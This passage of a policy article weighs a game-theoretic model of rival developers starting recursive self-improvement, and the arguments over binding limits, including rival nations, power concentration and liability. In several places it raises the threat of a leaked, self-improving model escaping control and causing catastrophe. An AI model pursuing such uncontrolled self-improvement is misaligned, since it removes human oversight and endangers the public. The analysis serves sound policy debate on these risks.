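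The model's least realistic assumption is that both parties agree about the risk. If they disagree, one confident developer can draw in a frightened one. In the middle case, suppose one party believes r is 1/2 and the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist starts. The pessimist would have preferred that nobody did, but it now expects −1.25 from joining in and −1.5 from staying out, so it joins in. Shared evidence about the risk could therefore help an agreement as much as penalties would, if it changed the optimist's mind.

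The model also treats starting RSI as a single yes-or-no decision, but in practice companies are adding automation step by step. Conitzer points out that people could create such a decision by defining a clear red line. Without one, RSI might start without either party noticing.

### The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits say people would lose the benefits of faster progress. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Trump has vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. A cap as low as MIRI's would leave current models in use but prevent better ones, including any that might have helped doctors or scientists.

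Delay may do less harm than this suggests, for a reason Anthropic itself has given. In a passage that Conitzer quotes, two Anthropic writers say that recursive improvement would not immediately transform daily life, because "more intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If the benefits have to wait for clinical trials and elections anyway, a few years' delay in the laboratory does less harm. Someone who expects RSI to cure most diseases quickly can reject this argument, but should then also expect its dangers to arrive quickly.

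Opponents also argue that rivals abroad might keep building while law-abiding companies wait. This objection is stronger against a national ban than against a treaty that both sides can verify. But measures that make restraint safer for one country can make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to slow AI development and tighten controls on exports to China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal a tactic for preserving American technological superiority, according to Newsbeast's *Προειδοποίηση για πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για τον άνθρωπο*, a Greek report that cites Reuters. China's foreign ministry asked for cooperation instead of confrontation. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, but this falls far short of letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

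Conitzer's game shows that "they will do it anyway" can be a sound reason to start, but only if the rival really is about to start and a second process would add little danger. If each new process adds substantial danger, joining in makes things worse even for the party that joins. A government that uses this argument should therefore have evidence for both assumptions.

A third worry is that limits would concentrate power. Whoever grants permission to train large models would have great influence over the economy, and a cap could lock in the present ranking of companies and countries. The leaders who signed the September call recognised this when they asked for stronger oversight that would not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Clymer and colleagues accept that spreading AI more widely can make power less concentrated and strengthen defences against misuse, but they still favour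 caution once a leaked model could keep improving until it could cause a catastrophe.

Leaving developers alone would not spread power either. Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that a handful of men already hold almost unlimited power over AI, and he argues that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept. The effect of any rules depends heavily on who writes them. Brakel warns governments not to give AI companies protection from legal liability as part of a deal on oversight. The one federal bill that Anthropic has backed began as an industry draft, and it would have let the government block a dangerous model only when the model posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Self-improvement could leave officials very little time to act once a threat was imminent.
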